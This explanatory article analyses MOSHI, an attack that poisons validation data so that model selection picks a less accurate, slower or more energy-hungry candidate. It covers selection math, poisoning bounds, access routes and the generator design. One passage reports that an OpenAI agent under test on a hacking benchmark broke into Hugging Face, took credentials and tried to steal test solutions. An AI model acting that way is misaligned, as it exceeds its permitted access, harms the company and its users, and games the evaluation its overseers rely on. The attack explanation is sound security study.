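# Poisoning the validation set to steer model selection

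## How a validation set chooses a model and what poisoning it means

In validation-set poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a developer uses to choose among trained models. Developers usually train several models, score each one on examples kept out of training, and deploy the one with the best score. An attacker who can alter those examples can change which model is chosen without touching any of the models. The one published attack built for this purpose is MOSHI (Model Selection Hijacking), from a group at the University of Padua.

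### Candidates, hyperparameters and three sets of data

Supervised learning starts from examples labeled with the right answer. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, pairs each 28-by-28-pixel image with a label from 0 to 9. A classifier takes in the pixels and returns ten probabilities, one per digit. Its output depends on adjustable values called parameters or weights. A neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons has 101,770 of them. Training adjusts these values in many small steps so that the network assigns more probability to the right labels.

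Other settings, called hyperparameters, are chosen before training starts and don't change during it. Two examples are depth, which is the number of layers an image passes through, and the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment during training. If the learning rate is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, training overshoots. Developers can't work out the best values in advance, so they try combinations. A developer who tries depths of 2, 5 and 10 layers with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 trains six candidate models, one for each combination. Real searches often cover more combinations. In *Moshi Moshi?*, the preprint that introduced MOSHI, Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) crossed ten depths with three layer widths and six learning rates, which gave them 180 digit classifiers to choose from.

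The developer splits the labelled images into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and fits the parameters of all six candidates on the training set. Training performance is a poor guide to which candidate is best, because a network can fit its training images very closely and still fail on new ones. So the developer ranks the candidates on the validation set, which none of them trained on. The winner's validation score tends to be slightly too high, because the developer chose that candidate for its high score, which is partly luck. The test set plays no part in the choice, so it gives a fairer estimate of how good the winner is.

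The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions. Under its definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data is used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", validation data to tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process", and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market.

### The hold-out rule

Write $C$ for the grid of hyperparameter settings, $h_c$ for the candidate that comes out of training with setting $c$, and $V$ for a validation set of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Hold-out selection keeps the candidate

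$$c^*(V) = \arg\min_{c \in C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h_c, x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly a candidate did on one example. In words: average each candidate's loss over the validation set and keep the candidate with the lowest average. This is the only selection rule that Petrucci and colleagues attack. Cross-validation, which rotates examples between training and validation, is a different procedure.

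The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of examples on which its most probable label is the right one. (Petrucci and colleagues at one point define accuracy as the share of incorrect outputs, which is an obvious slip.) Accuracy ignores how confident the model was. Log loss does not. For one example it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

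$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{correct label}).$$

The log loss on one example is 0.11 if the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten digits. The loss rises to 4.61 at a probability of 0.01 and 9.21 at 0.0001. Because it has no upper limit, changing one example out of $n$ can move average log loss by any amount, while it can move accuracy by at most $1/n$.

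Accuracy and log loss can rank two models differently. Suppose candidate A gets nine of ten validation images right, each with a probability of 0.9, but assigns the correct digit a probability of only 0.001 on the tenth. Candidate B gets eight right, each with a probability of 0.8, and misses two, assigning the correct digit 0.3 both times. A has the higher accuracy, 90% against 80%. But A's average log loss is 0.79, nearly nine tenths of it from the one confident mistake, and B's is 0.42, so a developer who selects on log loss keeps B.

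Choosing a model this way works only if the validation set resembles the data the model will later be used on. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites mixed evidence on what happens when it doesn't. In some cases, accuracy on one kind of data tracked accuracy on another almost linearly, and in others the two had no correlation or a negative one. A validation set from the wrong source can therefore rank candidates badly by accident, whereas a poisoner creates the mismatch on purpose and chooses how the data differ.

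### What the attacker changes

Poisoning a validation set means altering, adding or replacing examples in it so that the selection rule returns a different candidate. If $V'$ is the tampered set, the attacker wants $c^*(V') \neq c^*(V)$, and wants the new winner to have a particular property, such as being slow. The attacker changes only the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, which in turn changes the scores. The candidates $h_c$ were trained on clean data, and their weights do not depend on $V$. The developer's loss function and the code that finds the minimum also stay the same.

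Invented figures for the six digit classifiers show the effect:

| Depth | Learning rate | Average log loss, clean set | Average log loss, tampered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.001 | **0.08** | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | **0.71** |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

On the clean set, the five-layer network with the lower learning rate has the lowest loss. Every candidate does worse on the tampered set, but the ten-layer network with the lower learning rate now has the lowest loss, so the developer keeps it. This network still classifies digits reasonably well, and its loss of 0.09 on the clean set ranks second. But it is twice as deep as the five-layer network, so each answer takes longer. An attacker who wanted to reduce accuracy would instead have steered the developer toward the model in the last row.

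Petrucci and colleagues describe the chosen model as less optimal "yet legitimate". It is legitimate in that the attacker can only promote a candidate already on the grid. The chosen model cannot be less accurate than the worst candidate or slower than the slowest, so if all six were about equally accurate and fast, the attacker would gain almost nothing. This limit offers less protection when the grid is wide, as grids tend to be when developers do not know which settings will work.

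Even with a clean test set, the developer can miss that a better candidate was rejected. The test set gives a sound estimate of the selected model's performance, but developers usually run it on that model alone.

### How it differs from other attacks

In training-data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns the wrong parameters. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that ties a wrong answer to a trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) stamped a small white square on the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as one class, to test whether a model could learn to link the square with that class and still be accurate on clean images. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker modifies after the model is deployed, often too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the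 model.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists six attacker capabilities relevant to predictive systems: control of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs to a deployed system, and the ability to query that system. Control of validation data is not on the list. (What NIST calls "testing data control" concerns inputs at deployment, not the held-out test set.) NIST also observes that the literature mostly considers attacks at the training or deployment stage, and model selection falls between the two. Research on hyperparameters has left the same gap. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) treats poisoning and hyperparameter tuning together, but its attacker adds points only to the training set, and the loss on the defender's validation set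 measures the damage.

"Hijacking" is also the name of an older attack. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2022) poisoned training data so that a model would also perform a second, hidden task. They disguised images for the hidden task as ordinary training images. In one experiment, a classifier trained to recognise objects such as cats and trucks could also read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, while its accuracy on its original task fell by less than one per cent. The owner of such a model may be held responsible for a service they never meant to offer. Later work, such as *CAMH*, still uses "model hijacking" in this sense. In MOSHI, the attacker manipulates which model is selected, and the selected model has no second task.

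### Where the idea comes from

The attack began as a student thesis at the University of Padua, *Model Selection Hijacking Attack*, in which Petrucci (2024) tried to make a developer choose a model with high energy consumption by injecting poisoned data into the validation set alone. In February 2025, Petrucci and four co-authors posted a preprint that extended the aim to accuracy and speed, added a speech-recognition task to the image tasks, and named the attack MOSHI. The same five authors published a six-page version, *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues), in April 2026 at ESANN, a European conference on neural networks. It uses the same method, a generator that produces the poisoned samples, and its table of results contains the preprint's figures, rounded. The preprint and the conference paper therefore count as one set of experiments, not as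 a finding and its replication.

Both papers present MOSHI as the first attack on model selection. That claim is defensible if "model selection" means ranking finished candidates, but the broader idea is slightly older. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked neural architecture search, in which an algorithm designs the network instead of picking it from a short list. They poisoned the data used for the search, then retrained the resulting design on clean data so that any harm had to come from the choice of design. The search algorithm they tested largely withstood their crafted images, and random mislabelling did more damage. MOSHI, by contrast, leaves the training data clean throughout.

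### Three kinds of harm

MOSHI expresses the attacker's preference among candidate models as a hijack metric, a number computed for each candidate that the attacker wants to be high for the selected model. In principle the metric can be any measurable property, and the Padua group tried three kinds.

The attacker's most direct goal is worse accuracy on new data. Here the hijack metric is each candidate's loss on the original, clean validation set, so the attacker wants the candidate the developer would have ranked last. This is usually a network that learned too little from the training data or fitted it too closely.

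Slower answers are a different kind of damage because the hold-out rule never protected against them. The loss doesn't measure how long a model takes to answer, so a slow candidate with a good score can win even on clean data. The attacker only has to change the scores enough for a slow candidate to be chosen. Petrucci and colleagues cite driving and financial trading as settings where delay does harm.

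Models that use more energy are often slower, but not always. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping operations on zeros, so a network with more active neurons can use more energy on the same input. The attacks on energy and latency that NIST describes send queries to a deployed model. Hijacking model selection would instead make ordinary queries use more energy or take longer for as long as the model stays in service. This matters most for battery-powered devices and for anyone who pays by use.

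Every version of the attack requires an attacker who can read and modify the validation set. Pajola and colleagues at Padua suggest several ways to get this access. Public platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle distribute data sets already split into training and validation sets, and hundreds of projects may reuse the same split, so one tampered file could bias many selections. Companies that train models as a service often depend on data from their clients. The group also imagine a dishonest provider that supplies a tampered validation set to sell more computing time. This last case is the least convincing, because a provider that runs the selection itself could return the expensive model and report any score it liked. Poisoning the validation set would be useful to the provider only if the client runs the selection or can check it.

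## How many tampered examples change the choice

The number of examples an attacker has to change depends on how far ahead the best candidate is and how much one example can move a score. For example, on a validation set of 1,000 images, digit classifier A might get 920 right and digit classifier B 900.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 870 | 50 | 920 |
| A wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
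| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A leads by 20 images, or two percentage points. The whole lead comes from the 80 images that only one model gets right. The 870 that both get right and the 50 that both get wrong affect the two scores equally.

### Accuracy: eleven labels

Suppose the attacker takes an image that only A gets right and changes its label to the digit B predicted. A loses a point and B gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. Ten such changes produce a tie at 910, and the eleventh, which brings the altered share of the set to 1.1%, makes B win by 911 to 909. In general, reversing a lead of $g$ images takes $\lfloor g/2 \rfloor + 1$ changes of this kind, if there are enough images that only A gets right.

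Less efficient methods need about twice as many tampered examples. If the attacker changes each label to a digit that neither model gave, A loses a point per change but B gains nothing, so 21 changes are needed. Adding 21 images that only B gets right also works, since B then wins 921 to 920 out of 1,021.

All of this requires the attacker to know, or guess well, where the two models disagree. An attacker who relabels images at random, each to one of the nine other digits, mostly changes images that both models get right, which lowers both scores by one point. After 150 random changes, A would still lead by about 17 images on average. The expected lead reaches zero only after 900 changes, when each label is equally likely to be any of the ten digits.

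### Log loss: four images

Suppose the developer instead selects on log loss, and A averages 0.25 and B 0.30 on the 1,000 clean images, a total gap of 50. The attacker adds an image with a label to which A assigns a probability of one in a million and B assigns one half. A's loss on that image is 13.8 and B's is 0.7, so each such image narrows the gap by about 13.1. A is still ahead after three of them, but with four A averages 0.304 and B 0.302, so the developer chooses B. Four images are 0.4% of the enlarged set, about a fifth of the share the attacker had to add when the developer selected on accuracy.

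The added images can have correct labels, but A has to be confidently wrong about them while B is undecided. An oddly written digit could have that effect. One image would be enough if A gave its label a probability of $10^{-23}$. However, the scoring software may set a floor on probabilities. A floor of $10^{-15}$ caps the loss on each image at 34.5, so the attacker would need at least two images.

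A developer can cap the loss on each image at a much lower value, such as 2.30, the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits. If the clean gap stays at 50, each of the attacker's images then closes only 1.6 of it, so the attacker needs 32 images instead of four. Even an ideal image, on which B's loss is almost zero, closes at most 2.3, so the attacker would still need at least 22, close to the 21 needed when the developer selects by accuracy.

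The cap also changes the clean scores. In section 1's ten-image example, capping each loss at 2.30 would reverse the choice, because the model with one very confident mistake would average 0.33 instead of 0.79 and beat the other model's 0.42. A developer who cares about confident mistakes may not want that. Median-of-means selection, which compares medians of block averages, is another way to limit the influence of a few examples.

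### A general limit for bounded losses

If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, there is a limit to the harm an attacker can do. Accuracy meets this condition, with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let $L(c)$ and $L'(c)$ be the average loss of candidate $c$ on the original and tampered validation sets. Let $a$ be the candidate that is best on the original set and $t$ the one the developer chooses.

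Suppose first that the attacker replaces a share $\eta$ of the examples. Each replacement moves a candidate's average by at most $1/n$, so no average moves by more than $\eta$ in total. Therefore

$$L(t) \le L'(t) + \eta \le L'(a) + \eta \le L(a) + 2\eta.$$

The middle step holds because $t$ has the lowest average on the tampered set. The chosen model is at most $2\eta$ worse on the original set than the best candidate. In the digit example, the attacker changed 1.1% of the labels, which gives a limit of 2.2 points. B is 2 points worse than A, so the limit is close to what an attacker can achieve.

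If the attacker adds examples instead, and they make up a share $\eta$ of the enlarged set, each candidate's new average is a mixture:

$$L'(c) = (1-\eta)\,L(c) + \eta\,R(c),$$

where $R(c)$ is its average loss on the added examples. Since $L'(t) \le L'(a)$,

$$L(t) - L(a) \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,\bigl(R(a) - R(t)\bigr) \le \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

This is the number of added examples divided by the number of original ones, or 2.1 percentage points for 21 additions to 1,000 images.

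| Poisoning rate η | Limit if the attacker replaces examples | Limit if the attacker adds examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 2 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 10 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 11.1 points |
| 25% | 50 points | 33.3 points |
| 50% | 100 points | 100 points |

For a loss capped at $M$ instead of 1, both limits are $M$ times as large. Plain log loss is uncapped, so it has no limit of this kind at any poisoning rate above zero.

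No fixed rule that must pick one model using only the tampered set can do better than "keep the lowest average" in the worst case. The attacker produced the tie at 910 by changing ten labels in B's favour, but another attacker could have produced exactly the same data from a set on which B led by 20, by changing ten labels in A's favour. A fixed rule makes the same choice in both cases, and in one of them that choice is two percentage points worse, which is $2\eta$ for ten changes in 1,000. Tossing a coin would lose one point on average in either case.

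The same two numbers appear in a different problem from learning theory, in which an adversary corrupts the training examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary with unlimited computing power who can replace only examples selected at random. The untouched examples are still a fair sample, so the effect is the same as adding bad examples. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) studied a stronger adversary, who sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. Under mild conditions, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ against the first adversary and $2\eta$ against the second, according to the summary by Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* Randomised rules can do better, which fits the coin toss.

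More data doesn't remove the problem. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the first limit in terms of the noise rate. If that rate is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more, an error of $\varepsilon$ is out of reach regardless of the sample size. Validation sets behave similarly. With 50,000 images in the same proportions, A's lead would be 1,000 images and the attacker would have to change 501 labels, which is more work but still about 1% of the set.

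Both limits measure harm on the original validation set, which is a fair test if the candidates were trained independently of it. Blanc and colleagues point out that if an adversary corrupts the whole sample before it is split, the trained models may no longer be independent of the held-out part. Testing several models on that part and keeping the best then has no simple guarantee. This problem doesn't arise in MOSHI, because its attacker doesn't change the training data.

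### Latency and energy have no such limit

The limits apply only to the loss that the developer selects on, not to other properties of the chosen model. Suppose a third classifier, C, gets 918 images right and takes five times as long as A to answer. Two changed labels are enough to make C win by 920 to 918. The real loss in accuracy is 0.2 points, within the limit of 0.4, but that limit does not cover the increase in response time.

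This makes latency and energy the easier targets when a slow candidate scores nearly as well as the best one. Large grids probably contain many such pairs, since neighbouring settings often produce similar models. C is almost as accurate as A, so the switch would be hard to detect with a clean test set.

### The target must beat every rival

The attacker can only promote a candidate already on the grid, so the harm may be well below these limits. Replacing 10% of the validation set could in theory lower the selected model's accuracy by 20 points, but the drop is at most four points if the worst candidate is four points behind the best.

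The attacker also has to get the target past every other candidate. Say a classifier D gets 915 of the original images right, and the attacker adds 21 images that B and D get right and A gets wrong. B overtakes A, 921 to 920, but D wins with 936. To promote B, the attacker needs images on which B does better than both A and D.

In general, let $G_j$ be the target's total loss on the clean set minus that of rival $j$. Added examples $(x_i, y_i)$, for $i = 1, \dots, m$, promote the target $t$ only if

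$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(\ell(h_j, x_i, y_i) - \ell(h_t, x_i, y_i)\bigr) > G_j \quad \text{for every rival } j.$$

Petrucci and colleagues trained 180 digit classifiers, so the attacker's target must beat 179 others at once. The gap to the leader therefore gives only the minimum number of tampered examples. The real number depends on whether the attacker can find or make examples that the target gets right and almost all the other models get wrong. A close relative of the target, such as a network with one more layer, may be the hardest to beat because it tends to get the same examples right.

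### Sampling noise

Even an honest validation set is only a sample, and a different 1,000 images would have given different scores. For A and B, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.03 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 points. (The 0.05 and 0.03 are the shares of images that only A or only B gets right.) A's lead of two points is a little over twice that. If the true difference between the models is also two points, a fresh set of 1,000 images would put B ahead only about once in 80 tries.

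A smaller lead is much less reliable. If A were truly better by half a point and the models disagreed just as often, B would still come out ahead on nearly three in ten validation sets. When a grid has a dozen candidates within half a point of one another, the winner is close to arbitrary even without tampering. If an attacker promotes another of these candidates, the developer loses very little accuracy but may end up with a much slower model.

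Noise also helps hide the attack. After the eleven changes, the developer sees 911 against 909, a difference of 0.2 points. That looks like an ordinary near tie, and the developer has no reason to suspect from the scores that A was two points ahead the day before.

If the developer scored each model on a different set of 1,000 images, the standard error would rise to about 1.3 points. Scoring both models on the same images cancels much of this noise, since an unusually hard image lowers both scores. Label errors can cancel in the same way.

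### What accidental label errors do to rankings

Validation labels contain many accidental mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) published the best-known count in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On this measure, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The figure was 6% for ImageNet, a large photo collection whose validation set often serves as a test set.

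Correcting these errors hardly changed the order of 34 ImageNet models. To find out how common the errors would have to be to change it, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of images with corrected labels from its initial 2.9%. At 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, VGG-11 passed the larger VGG-19 once that share had risen by 5 percentage points. A developer who scored the models on the original labels would have kept the larger network in both cases.

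Northcutt and colleagues favour the explanation that larger networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes from the training data and are then marked correct for repeating them. This explanation is plausible, although they say they did not separate it from other causes. It matters for ordinary model selection because training and validation labels usually come from the same annotators.

Later counts of ImageNet's label errors are higher. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. The top two of the ten models they scored kept their places, but some lower-ranked models swapped. EffNetV2, trained on ImageNet's own labels, led the image-text model SigLIP2-g by 0.33 points on the original labels and trailed it by 0.76 on the new ones.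 This supports the idea that models score higher when the validation labels repeat mistakes they were trained on. However, the new scoring also accepts any of several labels for an image with several objects, so not all of the change comes from corrected errors.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied a much higher rate of label errors in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a strong classifier failed to recognise in any of 324 crops. About a third of the benchmark's images that come from ImageNet have no correct label. Yet correcting the labels left the ranking of 103 models largely intact. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90 or 0.93 depending on the images and the scoring, and top-ten models moved by up to two places. A τ of 0.93 means that about 96% of pairs kept their order. But a developer keeps only the top-ranked model, so even a small reordering could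 change the choice.

Guo also reports a result that may help explain why so many errors have so little effect. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. These images belong in the "both wrong" cell of the table above, where they lower every classifier's score without changing the differences between scores.

*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of this cancelling. In this benchmark, language models predict how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input. An automatic tool supplies the labels, and it agrees with human annotators on 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels. To see whether such errors could distort the ranking, the group corrupted labels at a target rate of 15%. In five of six prediction tests, at most 3 pairs of models changed order, out of 45 or 66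 pairs depending on the test.

They then compared errors shared by all models with errors drawn separately for each model. The gap between two models varied 1.8 to 3.0 times as much with separate errors. When the time labels were randomly corrupted, for instance, the standard deviation of the gap was 0.57 points with shared errors and 1.52 with separate ones. All candidates are scored against the same validation labels, so accidental errors in those labels are shared. In these prediction tests, resampling the problems also changed scores more than corrupting the labels did.

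In the sixth test, scoring every model on the same corrupted labels did not preserve the ranking. Chambon and colleagues moved memory labels one step towards lower memory use. Llama 4 Scout already tended to guess exactly one step too low, so the corrupted labels matched its mistakes, and its score rose by 5% while every other model's fell. Nine of 66 pairs of models changed order, though this ranking was easy to disturb because the leading models were close together to begin with.

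Labeling errors can also favor one system by accident. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines systems that turn questions into database queries, and reports only a weak correlation between their rankings before and after the annotations are corrected. On three questions, the correction changed CHESS's grade from wrong to right and SFT CodeS-15B's from right to wrong. Each of those faulty annotations had shifted the gap between the two systems by two correct answers, the same shift that each of the attacker's eleven labels produces.

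## How the MOSHI attack makes its poisoned samples

To promote a particular candidate model, an attacker must have access to the validation set and add samples on which that model beats its rivals. Petrucci and colleagues assume the attacker has this access and focus on making the samples.

### Access through public data sets

The Padua group's leading scenario involves a popular public data set with a ready-made split. As evidence that attackers can poison such data, the group cites *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). That paper shows that an outsider can poison widely used data, but not data of this kind, because neither of its two methods works on a fixed file in a Hugging Face repository. The first method targets data sets that are lists of web addresses with captions, where each user downloads the images separately. When a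 listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. The second targets periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker who knows the schedule can make an edit just before the snapshot.

An attacker could also have bought control of only a small share of the images. For $1,000, that share was about 0.01% to 0.61%, depending on the data set, while Petrucci and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 10%. A tiny share can still matter if the developer selects on log loss, as in section 2's example, where four images in 1,004 were enough. But if the developer splits the collection at random, some of the images on bought domains would end up in the training set too, and the attack would no longer leave the training data clean.

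Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison data. In one collection of about three million images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a squatter who served an advertisement in place of every image. They found no suspicious domains in a much larger collection.

An attacker needs write permission for a repository to change a fixed file in it, and stolen credentials can provide that. In November 2023 the security start-up Lasso began searching GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens that developers had left in public view. SecurityWeek reported that Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, and that 655 users' tokens had write permission. According to The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure*, the tokens gave write access to 14 data sets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. This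 is the most direct evidence for the public route, because a thief with the right token could have replaced a validation file. A later scan by the security firm Wiz, also covered by SecurityWeek, found leaked secrets, including some Hugging Face credentials, at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies that use GitHub.

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious data set ran code on one of its processing machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal data sets, but no evidence of tampering with public models, data sets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site).

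The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Eleven days after the disclosure, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the company concludes that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content it accessed was five data sets that seemed connected with such tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agent obtained write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit and no database write from the machines it examined. The breach makes write access at a major host look more attainable, but nobody is known to have used it to poison a validation set.

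### Access through a training service

An attacker might instead tamper with the data that clients send to a training service. This is plausible, though the Padua group cite no case of it. Clients usually send their training and validation examples together, and it is unclear why an attacker who can alter both would stop at the validation set, since poisoning the training data changes the models themselves.

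Poisoning only the validation data makes sense if the attacker can access only that file, or if the provider inspects training data more closely. It also suits an attacker who wants a slow model that otherwise works well. If the provider splits the data, the attacker can't tell which examples will end up in the validation set, so the published version of MOSHI doesn't apply.

Section 1 explained why a dishonest provider would rarely need the attack. Besides raising bills, a provider might use it to steer clients towards architectures that leak more information, a motive that Pajola and colleagues mention but don't test.

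### What the attacker knows

Both attackers know the full training set. The white-box attacker also has the trained candidates, including their parameters, and can run any input through them. The black-box attacker knows the candidates' architectures but does not have the trained models.

The attacker has more knowledge than the abstracts suggest. According to the preprint's abstract, the attack works "even without prior knowledge of the system". The conference version makes a stronger claim, that it works "without any access to training data, model internals, or system configuration". The part about training data could be accurate if "access" means the power to change them, but the rest is harder to reconcile with an attacker who knows every architecture on the grid.

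The black-box attacker uses this knowledge to train a stand-in, or surrogate, for every candidate. For the digit task, Petrucci and colleagues trained 180 candidates and 180 surrogates from the same grid, so each surrogate differs from its candidate mainly in the random parts of training, such as the starting weights.

The group justifies using surrogates by citing transferability, meaning that inputs that fool one model often fool another, sometimes even one with a different architecture or different training data. But the group's black-box experiments cover a much easier case, in which the attacker copies both the architecture and the training data. An outsider would have to guess the grid, and might get the learning rates or even the type of network wrong.

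This is a particular problem for the public route, because each project that uses a popular data set has its own grid, and the attacker has to guess it when preparing samples. Neither paper tests whether samples made for one grid steer selection on another. The dishonest provider has complete knowledge of the candidates but little use for the attack.

### Measuring what the attacker wants

The attacker first scores each candidate, or its surrogate, on the hijack metric. When the goal is worse accuracy, this metric is the clean validation loss, as noted in section 1.

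For latency, the score is the time a candidate takes to process a given set of inputs. That time depends mostly on the architecture and the hardware, so timing a surrogate should be nearly as informative as timing the original. Timings from the attacker's own hardware may be less informative if the developer will run the model on a different kind of chip.

Energy is harder to measure. Petrucci and colleagues suggest getting it from the operating system, but in their experiments they estimated it with a simulator of a specialised chip. They adapted the simulator from earlier work on "sponge" attacks, which use crafted inputs or manipulated training to make a network consume more energy. The simulator couldn't handle their speech-recognition networks.

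They therefore also used a simpler measure, the number of active neurons. The networks contain ReLU layers, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. On chips that skip zeros, fewer non-zero values should mean less energy use. The measure counts the non-zero outputs of all ReLU layers for each input, then averages this count over many inputs. For example, if a network has three layers of 32 neurons and an image leaves 12, 20 and 10 of them non-zero, the count is 42 out of a possible 96. This count is called the $\ell_0$ norm. Computing it doesn't require a simulator, but the attacker needs white-box access to the network or has to use surrogates.

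To support the substitution, Petrucci and colleagues compared the count with simulated energy in digit networks of one to ten layers, with 32 neurons per layer, and reported a correlation. Both should grow as layers are added, so the correlation doesn't show whether the count also rises with energy among networks of equal depth.

The number of non-zero activations is a poor guide to how much extra energy a model uses. In the attack on the full digit grid, the promoted model had 6.29 times as many non-zero activations as the model that should have won, but used only 1.24 times as much simulated energy. This mismatch matters more for judging the damage than for carrying out the attack, which mainly needs the count to put the candidates in roughly the right order.

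### What a variational autoencoder does

MOSHI produces its poisoned samples with a modified variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. The VAE's encoder turns an image (784 numbers for MNIST) into a much shorter list of numbers called a latent code, and its decoder turns a latent code back into an image.

An ordinary autoencoder learns only to reproduce its inputs. It can scatter their codes in any pattern that lets the decoder tell them apart, even one with large gaps. A code picked at random will often fall into a gap and decode to a smudge, so the network is bad at generating new digits.

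A VAE closes the gaps by giving each image a small cloud of codes instead of a single point. For each number $j$ in the code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. During training, the decoder rebuilds the image from a random point in the cloud, so it learns to decode nearby codes as well. Training also pulls all the clouds towards the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and spread 1. To make a new image, one draws a code from that distribution and decodes it.

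The training loss adds up these two demands:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. Petrucci and colleagues used binary cross-entropy for the digits, which is a log loss on each pixel, and mean squared error for colour photos and speech. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a cloud is from the standard normal distribution. For clouds of the usual kind, it is

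$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A one-number code with mean 0 and spread 1 has a divergence of zero. Moving the mean to 2 raises the divergence to 2. The terms conflict because narrow, well-separated clouds make images easier to rebuild but increase the divergence.

MOSHI builds on a conditional VAE, which takes the label as an additional input. The attacker can, for example, generate an image of a 7 and use it as a validation example labelled 7.

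### Adding the candidates to the loss

The modified version is the hijacking variational autoencoder, or HVAE. It tests each generated sample on the candidate models and takes their losses into account. A high loss is desirable for candidates the attacker wants to reject, so each candidate $c$ gets a weight that depends on its hijack metric $m(c)$:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\max_k m(k) - m(c)}{\max_k m(k) - \min_k m(k)}.$$

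The candidate with the lowest metric gets a weight of 1, and the one with the highest, which is the attacker's target, gets 0. The other candidates get weights in between. The attacker computes these weights once, before training the generator.

The hijacking cost is the average of the candidates' losses on the generated samples, each multiplied by its weight:

$$H = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \alpha_c \, L(h_c, S_{\text{gen}}).$$

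Here $|C|$ is the number of candidates and $S_{\text{gen}}$ the set of generated samples. Suppose an attacker wants the slowest of three models to win:

| Latency | Weight α | Loss on generated samples | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 ms | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 30 ms | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5, and dividing by three gives a hijacking cost of 1.83. If these samples replaced the whole validation set, the 30 ms model would be selected, with a loss of 2.

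An outlier changes the weights a lot. With a fourth model that takes 210 ms, the first three would have weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.90, and the new one would have 0. The generator would then push against the three faster models almost equally. Similarly, when the attacker wants worse accuracy and one candidate failed to train properly, that candidate's loss may be far above all the others, which gives nearly every other candidate a weight close to 1.

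### The training loop

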